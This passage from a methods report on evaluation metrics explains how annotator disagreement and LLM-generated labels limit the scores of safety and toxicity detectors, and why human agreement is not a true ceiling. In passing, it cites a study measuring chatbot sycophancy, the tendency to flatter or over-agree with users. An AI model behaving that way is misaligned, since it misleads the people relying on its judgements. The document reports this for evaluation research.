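Suppose a test set has 800 items on which everyone agrees and 200 on which annotators split 60/40. The highest score any detector can reach, however much it is trained, is (800 × 1 + 200 × 0.6) / 1,000, or 92%.

The formula also works for more than two labels. Some records in ATBench seem to fit two adjacent categories equally well, and each such record contributes 0.5 to the average.

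A majority vote is easier to predict than one person's label. Three annotators will side with the more common view of a 60/40 item with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648, which raises the ceiling to about 93%. Larger panels raise it further:

| Annotators voting on each item | Chance that the vote follows the more common view of a 60/40 item | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92.0% |
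| 3 | 65% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 68% | 93.7% |
| 11 | 75% | 95.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 99.6% |

The items in the last row are as contested as those in the first. Two people in five would still reject the label, but their disagreement no longer lowers the detector's score.

### F1 and rare behaviours

Ambiguity can lower F1 far more than accuracy when the behaviour is rare. Suppose everyone calls 40 responses unsafe and 860 safe, and 40% of annotators would call each of another 100 responses unsafe. One annotator labels each response, so about 40 of the 100 unclear ones end up with the label "unsafe". A detector that handles the clear responses perfectly only has to decide what to do with the rest:

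| Expected result | Unclear responses left unflagged | Unclear responses all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 80 |
| False positives | 0 | 60 |
| False negatives | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Accuracy can reach 96%, but F1 can reach only about 0.73, because F1 doesn't count the clearly safe responses a detector gets right, and there are 860 of those. It depends on the 80 or so responses labelled unsafe, half of which are unclear. If 440 responses were clearly unsafe and 460 clearly safe, the same 100 unclear responses would still limit accuracy to 96%, but F1 could reach 0.96.

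The two metrics also rank detectors differently. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of flagged items and unsafe-labelled items. If a share s of annotators call a response unsafe, flagging it adds 2s on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever s is more than half the current F1. In this example, s is 0.4 for the unclear responses, which is more than half the current F1 of 0.67, so flagging them raises F1. A team that tunes a filter for F1 may therefore block responses that most annotators consider safe.

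Using a majority vote of three in this example raises the accuracy ceiling to 96.5% but lowers the F1 ceiling to 0.70, because only about 35 of the unclear responses get a majority for unsafe and it is still hard to predict which ones.

Ambiguity barely lowers AUROC. A detector that gives the unclear responses medium scores would still rank about 98% of pairs correctly against single annotators' labels. The same 100 responses therefore lower accuracy by 4 points, AUROC by 2 points and F1 by 27 points.

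### When an LLM supplies the labels

An LLM annotator that always gives an item the same label removes this uncertainty from the test set. The highest possible score against its labels is 100%, even on items people disagree about, and a detector trained on enough of those labels can come close to it.

Using an LLM's labels does not change the highest score a detector can reach against human labels. In the example with 800 clear items and 200 split 60/40, a perfect copy of the LLM would match a randomly chosen person on 92% of items if the LLM always chose the more common label for the unclear ones. It would match on 90% if the LLM did so half the time and on 88% if it never did. The detector could score near 100% against the LLM's labels in all three cases.

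When a detector is scored against labels from a single LLM run, variation between runs limits the accuracy it can reach. In the test by Weng and colleagues, identical runs of GPT-5.4-mini differed on 6.8% of verdicts. If an LLM gives its less common answer to an item with probability m, two runs differ on that item with probability 2m(1 − m), which is between m and 2m. The average m is therefore between 3.4% and 6.8%. The best possible detector always predicts the more common answer, so the accuracy ceiling against one run is between 93.2% and 96.6%.

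A detector that scores well against one LLM's labels may score worse against another's. Oesterling and colleagues had several LLMs label BeaverTails items, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them, including pairs from the same model family. A detector that copied one of these models perfectly would therefore score only 80% to 90% against another. Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree more than the LLMs did, but the original crowdworkers disagreed on about 18% of safe-or-unsafe labels, within the same range.

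### Independent and shared errors

Wrong labels also hold scores down, even on items that have one right answer. Let a be the probability that the detector is right about an item and b the probability that the label is right. With two possible labels, they match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

measured accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For a detector that is right 95% of the time and labels that are right 90% of the time, this gives a score of 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. A detector that was always right would score 90%. The correction that Lee and colleagues apply to a judge's results also works here, with the labels' accuracy, b, as both sensitivity and specificity. It recovers the detector's true accuracy: (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.95.

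*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when callers have finished speaking, uses this kind of limit. The paper estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A detector that scored much higher than that would be matching labelling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label quality was not yet the main limit on its score. The estimate is rough, partly because the listener also got three clips wrong.

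The formula fails when the detector and the labels make the same mistakes. If s is the share of items on which both are wrong, the general version is:

measured accuracy = a + b − 1 + 2s

Each extra percentage point of shared errors adds two points to the score. With 1,000 items, 100 of them wrongly labelled:

| Detector's true accuracy | Errors shared with the labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
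| 95% | 5 (independent errors) | 86% |
| 95% | 30 | 91% |
| 95% | 50 | 95% |
| 90% | 80 | 96% |
| 90% | 100 | 100% |

A detector trained on the same LLM's labels may learn most of its mistakes and beat a more accurate detector by 10 points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar distortion when LLMs graded other models on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. It also understated the accuracy of more accurate models. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own provider or family.

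Labels from a different LLM reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were as informative as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Some of the 51 items may have had wrong or disputable reference labels, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

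*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of judging model. It lists rater disagreement as one possible cause but concludes that its data can't separate the causes. To measure s for a particular detector, a team can take a sample that people labelled blind and count the items that both the detector and the LLM got wrong.

### Estimating a ceiling from label distributions

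*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the accuracy ceiling for two-label tasks from label shares. For each item, it takes the smaller share, which is the chance that even the best answer will be wrong. The average over items is the lowest achievable error rate, known as the Bayes error. If four items have "unsafe" shares of 100%, 90%, 60% and 30%, the smaller shares are 0%, 10%, 40% and 30%. These average 20%, so the accuracy ceiling is 80%.

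The calculation uses only the vote counts, so a team could do it for private conversations without a detector or the conversations themselves. If the shares are exact, a random sample of 1,000 items puts the estimate within about 2 points of the true value with 95% confidence.

This shortcut works for accuracy. For other metrics, Foley (2018) proposed simulation in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, using 343 web pages that annotators had rated for controversy. In one version, Foley drew a random label from each page's annotations as the simulated system's answer and treated the average of those annotations as the truth. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a median AUROC of 0.89. When the truth was also a randomly drawn label, the median was 0.85. Other assumptions about how annotators err gave medians as low as 0.64.

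The best published system had scored 0.856, and Foley concluded that further gains on this dataset would not be believable. That conclusion is too strong. The simulated system is one annotator, and a detector can do better than one annotator by predicting what most of them would say. To estimate a ceiling by simulation, a team has to simulate the best possible detector:

1. Estimate the label distribution for each item.
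2. Draw reference labels in the same way that the dataset's labels were made, for example by a vote of three.
3. Score a detector that knows the distributions, but not the draws, and uses them as well as the metric allows.
4. Repeat many times and record the average score and its spread.

The spread is useful because a real test set is only one sample. In the rare-behaviour example, the best detector averages an F1 of 0.73, but it could easily score anywhere from 0.67 to 0.78 on one test set of 1,000 responses. A score of 0.76 therefore does not show that a detector has exceeded the ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes the same point about ceilings on correlations, which models can exceed through sampling noise.

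### Why few ratings make the ceiling look too high

Nobody knows the true label shares, so researchers estimate them from the votes of a few annotators. Suppose three people rate an item on which the population splits 60/40. They will agree unanimously 28% of the time, and the item will look unambiguous. The other 72% of the time they will split two to one, which puts the smaller share at 33%. The average estimate of the smaller share is therefore 0.72 × 33%, or about 24%, when the true figure is 40%.

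In the 1,000-item example, this raises the estimated ceiling from 92% to 95.2%. With one rating per item, every item looks clear and the estimate is 100%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that a limited number of ratings can't lower the average estimate.

The estimate is circular because the same votes determine both which answer is best and how often that answer is right. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's votes to estimate the label distribution and the other's for scoring.

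Splitting has a cost, because a small group will often pick the less common label by chance. An answer chosen from a few votes can't do better on fresh votes than the best possible answer, so the result tends to be too low. The two approaches therefore fall on either side of the true ceiling, which is 92% here:

| Ratings per item | Same ratings choose and score the answer | Half choose, the other half score |
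|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 91.4% |

With an odd number of ratings, the extra one goes to the group that chooses. A team with three ratings per item could report both figures and say the ceiling is probably between them.

#### Correcting the bias

Inoshita also corrects the estimate itself. The method uses the whole dataset to estimate which patterns of votes are common, such as near-unanimity on one label or an even split between two. It then adjusts each item's shares towards the patterns that fit its votes, so three matching votes count as good evidence, but not proof, that an item is clear.

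In a simulation where the lowest possible error rate was 26.1%, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 7.2 percentage points with three ratings per item and by 4.4 points with five. The corrected estimate was off by 0.3 points or less. Its 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true value 75% of the time with three ratings and 89% with five. The simulation also used the same family of distributions that the method assumes, so the method may perform worse on real data.

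Inoshita mainly used GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% without correction to 39.1% with an estimator that tends to overestimate it. The classifier's error rate of 38.8% was therefore either 13 points above the minimum or about equal to it, depending on the estimate. The only conclusion Inoshita considers safe is that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

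Detecting offensive tweets is closer to a safety task. The estimated minimum error there was between 17.3% and 21.2%, so a detector scored against one annotator's labels could reach at most roughly 79% to 83% accuracy.

#### Scores above the ceiling

Inoshita treats it as a warning sign when a classifier's error rate is below the estimated minimum by more than the confidence interval allows. The score ceiling implied by that minimum may be too low, test labels may have leaked into the training data, or the score and the ceiling may refer to different kinds of reference label. Under this rule, the result can't be used to claim that the classifier is superhuman.

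Ushio and colleagues describe a case where the estimated minimum error was higher than the error rate of an existing model, which was 0.05% at telling animals from other things in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The estimate came from people who had labelled the shrunken images, whereas the original labels were in effect based on the full-size ones. A safety team could make the same mistake by asking annotators to judge single messages and then using their disagreement to estimate the minimum error for labels based on whole conversations.

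#### Slips and LLM probabilities

Accidental labeling errors lower the estimated ceiling. If annotators make such errors 5% of the time in the 1,000-item example, the ceiling against one annotator falls from 92% to 87.8%. This limits any detector scored against those labels, but only 8 of the 12.2 points lost come from ambiguity. Better quality control could recover the other 4.2.

Inoshita tries to separate ambiguity from annotator noise by estimating how often each annotator gives a label unrelated to the item. For offensive tweets, this correction lowered the estimated minimum error from 17.3% to 13.7%. In simulations, however, the method could badly overestimate noise when each item had only about three ratings. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates careless labels from systematic disagreement between groups of annotators. It worked well overall in simulations, but it overestimated disagreement when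 there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot.

To save on ratings, researchers could ask an LLM for the probability that an item is unsafe. Ushio and colleagues show that such probabilities can be misleading even if they are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that 70% of the items given a probability of 0.7 are unsafe. Suppose half of all items are clearly unsafe, half are clearly safe, and an LLM answers 0.5 every time. The LLM is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated ceiling on a detector's score is 50% when the true ceiling is 100%. Their method can correct distorted probabilities if the probabilities rank the items in the right order and each item also has one label from the population of interest. The ranking condition is demanding for an LLM, which may misread the same rule throughout a dataset.

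### How many ratings per item

The number of ratings needed depends mostly on how evenly annotators divide. Ushio and colleagues show that the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of ratings on items with a clear majority, but only in inverse proportion to its square root on evenly split items. In the example, 10 ratings per item bring the estimate within 1 point of the true ceiling, and 20 bring it within half a point. If the 200 unclear items were split 50/50 instead of 60/40, the estimate would still be about 1 point too high with 50 ratings per item.

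Three to five ratings per item are therefore too few without a correction, and 10 to 20 are a reasonable target for estimating an accuracy ceiling. A subset of the test set is enough for this. With a budget of 6,000 ratings, a team could rate 2,000 items three times each or 300 items 20 times each. In the example, the first plan would give an estimate of 95.2% with a margin of about half a point, which excludes the true value. The second would give 92.4% with a margin of about 2 points, which includes it. In Inoshita's simulations, the confidence interval around the uncorrected estimate also missed the true value in all 100 simulated datasets.

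Ratings on a scale, such as severity scores, need similar numbers of raters for a different reason. Researchers often measure how well a model's scores correlate with the average human rating, and an average of few ratings is noisy. The expected correlation can be no higher than the square root of the average's reliability, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people how safe streets looked in photographs. The limit was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of word meanings, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would require about 14 raters per item for words on their own and 25 to 29 for words in context.

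Comparing two models can take even more ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on real datasets, including one on toxicity. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough to detect modest differences reliably. With 1,000 items and average error as the metric, they needed at least 25 ratings per item. With a fixed budget, collecting up to 100 ratings per item on fewer items sometimes worked better, but when the metric counted which model was closer on each item, it was better to have more items than more ratings per item.

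### An early correction of toxicity scores

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed early on how much disagreement a good score can hide. It studied how often individual annotators would agree with a classifier's decisions, using 1.8 million online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. Published classifiers had reached an AUROC of 0.95 on this dataset when scored against aggregated labels.

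Gordon and colleagues first removed labels that annotators would not usually give, using comments that some annotators had seen twice. If a person departs from their usual label with probability p, two of their labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is 0.176. After the correction, a 60/40 vote becomes roughly 65/35. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scored classifiers against all of them.

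| | Majority label, usual test set | Majority label, corrected test set | Trained model, usual test set | Trained model, corrected test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that, even after the correction, about half of the "toxic" labels that individual annotators gave were on comments that most annotators considered acceptable. By contrast, always predicting the majority label was 99.7% accurate at identifying which sense of a word a sentence used.

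The majority-label results, which Gordon and colleagues describe as the highest any classifier could achieve, are a maximum for accuracy but not for the metrics in the table. A detector could reach a recall of 1 by flagging everything, and the trained model's recall was already slightly higher than the majority-label recall (0.499 against 0.494). The AUROC of 0.73 isn't a maximum either, because a yes-or-no answer can't rank a comment that annotators disagree on between a clearly toxic one and a clearly harmless one. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, predicting the majority label gives an AUROC of 0.75, while ranking responses by the share of annotators who call them unsafe gives 0.98.

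The correction for inconsistency was also only partial. Gordon and colleagues tested it on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, using each person's most frequent label as the target. It closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUROC. They also acknowledge that the method counts a decision as wrong if it differs from someone's usual label, even though that person might accept it.

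Later work has paid more attention to which people a classifier should agree with. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning, which lets the people who run a classifier choose whose judgements it should follow. According to the research institute Stanford HAI, moderators chose groups that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and this changed 14% of toxicity decisions. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a wider move towards scoring models on individual annotators' labels or on the whole label distribution.

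Scoring against the distribution of annotators' votes lets a detector report that an item is contested, but a small panel still limits its score. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares predictions with the votes of three annotators on sexism in Arabic comments. Its distance measure adds up the errors in the two label shares, so any yes-or-no prediction is at least 0.67 away from a two-to-one vote. A detector that reports shares can do better, but if 40% of the population would call a comment sexist, a detector that reports exactly 40% will still be 0.46 away from a three-person vote on average, because three votes can't divide in that proportion.

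Another response is to have the detector send contested items to people. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether disagreement among five LLM agents can identify the quarter of hate-speech items on which human annotators disagree most. In the example with 800 clear items and 200 unclear ones, a detector that sent exactly the unclear items to moderators could reach 100% accuracy on the rest. The moderators would still disagree about those 200 items, so the platform would need a rule for whose decision stands.

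## Whether human agreement is the ceiling

Many researchers use a simpler limit on a detector's score: how often people agree with each other. The argument has three steps:

1. People decide what the correct label is.
2. Two people give the same label only part of the time, say on 68% of items.
3. Therefore, no system can match people's labels on more than 68% of items.

In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen's *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* quoted six language-processing papers that state that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform. One says that average agreement figures should be seen as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six cites a source for this rule, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), which recommends tools to AI agents, still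 calls the agreement between its two annotators a "human ceiling".

### Where the argument fails

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps, because a system can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every item has a usual label, which each annotator independently gives 80% of the time. Two annotators agree when both give it (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both give the other label (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time. A system that always gives the usual label agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because only the annotator can depart from the usual label in that comparison.

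A detector can agree with each of two annotators more often than they agree with each other, even when neither is careless. Suppose a strict annotator flags the worst 300 of 1,000 responses and a lenient one flags only the worst 100. They agree on 800. A detector that flags the worst 200 agrees with each of them on 900.

Agreement does constrain the accuracy ceiling, though not in the way the rule claims. Suppose there are two possible labels, a large pool of annotators, and a reference label from one annotator drawn at random. If two random annotators agree on a share A of items, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2:

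| Agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible accuracy ceiling | Highest possible accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

For a given agreement figure, the ceiling is highest when annotators divide in the same proportion on every item, as in the 80% example. The ceiling equals the agreement figure only if every item is either unanimous or split 50/50. Otherwise, a good enough detector can beat human agreement. On an evenly split item, the best system and a second annotator both match the label half the time.

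### Systems that have done it

Boguslav and Cohen looked for systems that scored above human agreement. Their search service examined about 100 papers and found six that reported such systems, 20 in total. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in recordings of real trials. The 20 systems had a median score of 0.84, compared with a median human agreement of 0.75.

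These cases show that systems can score above human agreement, but not how often, because the search selected for them. For the systems in the analysis that stayed below human agreement, the median score was 0.59 and the median agreement was 0.76. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not noise because scores and agreement correlate strongly across them (0.81). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only the pairs in which the second number is higher creates a correlation of about 0.5 even between random numbers.

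The comparisons also often measure a system's F1 against an agreement figure such as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero and the two measures coincide. With safe-or-unsafe labels, the measures can differ. In the earlier example where two annotators each flagged half the responses and agreed on 94% of them, kappa was 0.88, but one annotator's F1 against the other would be 0.94. A detector with an F1 of 0.90 would seem to beat human agreement if compared with the kappa, even though its F1 is lower than the annotator's.

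Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating the whole process and using the same metric for people and system. Each item had one numerical feature, and the higher its value, the more likely an annotator was to label the item positive. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items and all of 100 test items. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learned from the training labels, and Richie and colleagues compared its answers with each annotator's test labels. The averages over 100 runs were:

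| | Annotator against annotator | Model against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.35 |

A kappa of 0.16 is far lower than most teams would accept, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment under more realistic conditions. They varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds differed, and how much they relied on a second feature hidden from the model. They also tested a version of the model whose answers were partly random. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of 54 combinations, including one where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and some reliance on the hidden feature.

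The model did better when the two annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise between them, like the detector that flags 200 responses in the earlier example. Seven of its eight failures came from the version that answered partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, shared a threshold, and were influenced half as much by the hidden feature as by the visible one. People who see something a system misses can therefore agree with each other more than with the system. Richie and colleagues chose the range of influence to produce both outcomes, so 46 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often real systems exceed human agreement.

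### The reference has to be the same

A system's score against a majority vote is not comparable with agreement between two individuals, because a majority is easier to predict. In the example where each annotator gives the usual label 80% of the time, the figures are:

| | Matches one other person | Matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A person outside the panel of three | 68% | 74% |
| A person on the panel | 68% | 84% |
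| A system that always gives the usual label | 80% | 90% |

The system's 90% is 22 points above the 68% agreement between two people. When the system and a person outside the panel are scored against the same reference, the system leads by 12 points on individual labels and 16 on majority labels. People on the panel score higher against the majority because their own votes helped form it.

This affects a result on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o judged whether a chatbot's advice suggested that the user had done anything wrong, and three people labelled each of 300 responses. GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while pairs of people matched each other 75.2% of the time.

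The judge's score is higher than the human agreement rate, but the judge was compared with the majority label and the annotators with one another. With three yes-or-no labels per response, 75.2% agreement implies that the annotators were unanimous on about 63% of responses and split two to one on 37%. The average annotator therefore matched the majority, which included their own vote, about 88% of the time. The judge's average match with individual annotators could be anywhere from 69% to 81%, depending on which responses it got wrong. It exceeds 75.2% only if a disproportionate share of the judge's mistakes were on the split responses. That is plausible, because LLMs tend to do worse on such items, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

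*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) has a similar mismatch. Its best LLM matched adjudicated labels 79.9% of the time, slightly above the 79.2% agreement between people who labelled independently.

LLMs usually agree with individual people about as much as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), LLM judges rated the safety of models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on a sample of 80 examples. They gave the same score as an individual person 84.7% of the time, while two people gave the same score 80.9% of the time. The judge used by Huang and colleagues agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other in both of its checks.

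*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLMs with three experts in judging whether answers matched a reference answer. The experts had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. By the paper's criterion, four LLMs agreed with the experts clearly more than the experts agreed with each other, but the highest kappa was only 0.81. Han and colleagues suggest that such models are either more reliable than people or oversimplify complex judgements. A more ordinary explanation is that a judge that gives the most common verdict on each answer will agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other.

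LLMs have the clearest advantage where people agree least. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three people label the same texts for 14 political science tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Between people | Between people and LLMs, except the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
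| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the second group of tasks, all 12 of these LLMs agreed with the three human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators were the paper's authors, who deliberately didn't train together or discuss hard cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have made human agreement harder for the LLMs to exceed.

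### Beating a typical annotator on DICES

The DICES conversations allow a better comparison because so many people rated each one. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, measured how closely LLMs and individual annotators tracked the share of 112 annotators who called each conversation unsafe:

| Rater | Correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|
| Median annotator | 0.51 |
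| GPT-4, asked only for a rating | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, asked to analyse the conversation first | 0.59 |
| Average of three random annotators | 0.72 |

The LLM figures here are based on yes-or-no ratings, the same kind the annotators gave. With the better prompt, GPT-4 outperformed about 81% of individual annotators. The result depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-3.5 stayed below the median annotator with both prompts, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the median only when they analysed the conversation first.

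When Movva and colleagues randomly split their 112 annotators into two halves, the halves' average scores had a correlation of 0.95. The average of all 112 is therefore reliable enough that a detector with graded scores could in principle reach a correlation of about 0.99 with it. A team that treated the median annotator as the ceiling would instead have concluded that GPT-4 had no room to improve.

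Much of the remaining gap came from consistent differences in standards. GPT-4 labelled 27 conversations safe that most annotators labelled unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a subject such as medicine or law. GPT-4 also labelled 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators labelled safe, and most of these involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful message. A clearer prompt could specify the standard, so these mismatches are not a fixed limit.

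### A bound on the annotators' accuracy

If each item has one true label, agreement between annotators can also put an upper bound on their own accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this bound to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the true labels.

Two annotators always agree when both are right. If each is right with probability a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least a² of the time. Their agreement is therefore at least a², which gives:

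average annotator accuracy ≤ √agreement

Annotators who agree 68% of the time can be at most 82% accurate on average. The exact theorem gives a looser bound for small groups because it includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.

Xu and colleagues then use how often the model matches the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote, as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. This works if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than to repeat the mistake. If this lower bound is higher than the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

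Some models from 2018 to 2020 passed the test. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best model matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time, while the annotators could be at most 90.4% accurate. Allowing for sampling error, Xu and colleagues put the confidence in this result above 99.9%. On classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the best model also passed, with 97.1% against a maximum of 96.0% for the annotators, but the confidence was only 62%. No model passed when the sentiment scale had five levels.

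The square root is an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy, not on a model's score. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is better than an expert or a majority vote, and failing it doesn't show that a model is worse than people. The sycophancy judge, for example, would fail because its minimum accuracy (81.5%) is below the annotators' maximum (about 87% even with the tighter bound), but its true accuracy could still be higher than theirs.

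Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on images where annotators had to pick the most common colour or shape. They are less certain to hold for safety labels, because a detector that repeats the annotators' mistakes can match their labels more often than it is correct. Ambiguous items have no single true label, so the test doesn't apply to them.

### What the rule gets right

Human agreement predicts how well systems will do, even though they can exceed it. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen analysed, including those that scored below human agreement, the correlation between agreement and score was 0.51. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, it was 0.48 between runs, even though the model usually beat the annotators. *SemClinBr*, a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier paper's view that agreement indicates how hard a task is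 but doesn't limit a system's performance.

The pattern also appears within a single dataset. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. An LLM judge giving yes-or-no answers scored 0.93 on turns where all five agreed, 0.80 where three or four agreed, and 0.76 where the most common label had only two votes.

A score far above human agreement can also be a warning sign. If annotators agree on 80% of items and a detector matches single annotators' labels on 85%, nothing is necessarily wrong. A score of 95%, however, exceeds the 89% maximum in the earlier table by more than chance would explain on a large test set. Possible causes include leaked test labels and a detector that has learned to recognise who labelled each item.

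For example, suppose the strict annotator from earlier labelled every response about drugs and the lenient one labelled every response about weapons. A detector could learn to be strict about drugs and lenient about weapons, and match all 1,000 labels. Its perfect score would reflect how the team had divided the work, and would fall if the annotators swapped subjects.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), simulated how annotators' habits affect scores. They created 3,000 items with known labels, added annotation errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the errors were random, the network scored lower against the annotators' labels than against the true ones, because it couldn't predict the errors. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against their labels could be higher than its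 true accuracy. If the features were only weakly related to the true labels, this happened even when the annotators' kappa was above 0.8.

Real datasets provide some evidence of the same problem. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data. On one set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split. On two other datasets, it fell in only about half of the comparisons, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other. The annotators had written the examples as well as labelled them, so the models could learn their writing habits. Many safety datasets also contain prompts written by a small number of people or LLMs. Keeping some writers' prompts out of the training data and testing on them would show whether a model relies on the writers' habits.

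### Using agreement as a minimum

The accuracy ceiling is at least as high as the rate at which two random annotators agree, so a detector that agrees with individual annotators less often than that can still improve. A detector that has reached that rate may also be able to improve, and a team needs the label distributions to find out by how much.

Very high agreement between people also makes ambiguity an unlikely explanation for a system's mismatches with them. In *SkillSelect-Serve*, two people rated how relevant 300 tools were to users' requests, with a kappa of 0.97. The LLM judge disagreed with their consensus on 108 of the 300. In 100 of those cases, the people gave the higher rating, so the judge was applying a stricter standard.

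Low agreement is harder to interpret, because a better codebook may raise it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then had everyone label the same texts again. Alpha among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that rise could have come from seeing the texts a second time, but most of the recent LLMs also agreed more with the humans, which familiarity can't explain. A team that treated 0.27 as the ceiling would have mistaken a fault in its instructions for a limit on what any system could achieve.

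## How to report label quality and score ceilings

Suppose a paper on a new detector reports only "F1 = 0.81, kappa = 0.7". The kappa could compare two people, two LLMs, or an LLM with a person. The F1 could be close to the best score the labels allow or far below it. These omissions matter because developers use such scores to make decisions. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to ship with it. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of these evaluations.

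To interpret a detection score, a reader needs to know who or what made the labels, how the team chose the items that people checked, and how well the annotators agreed on each category, with confidence intervals. The counts behind the agreement figures show the direction in which annotators differ. A paper should also explain how the team handled ambiguous items. If it gives a score ceiling, it should state the metric, the kind of reference label, the group of annotators and the uncertainty.

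### A model paragraph

This paragraph reports on an invented dataset:

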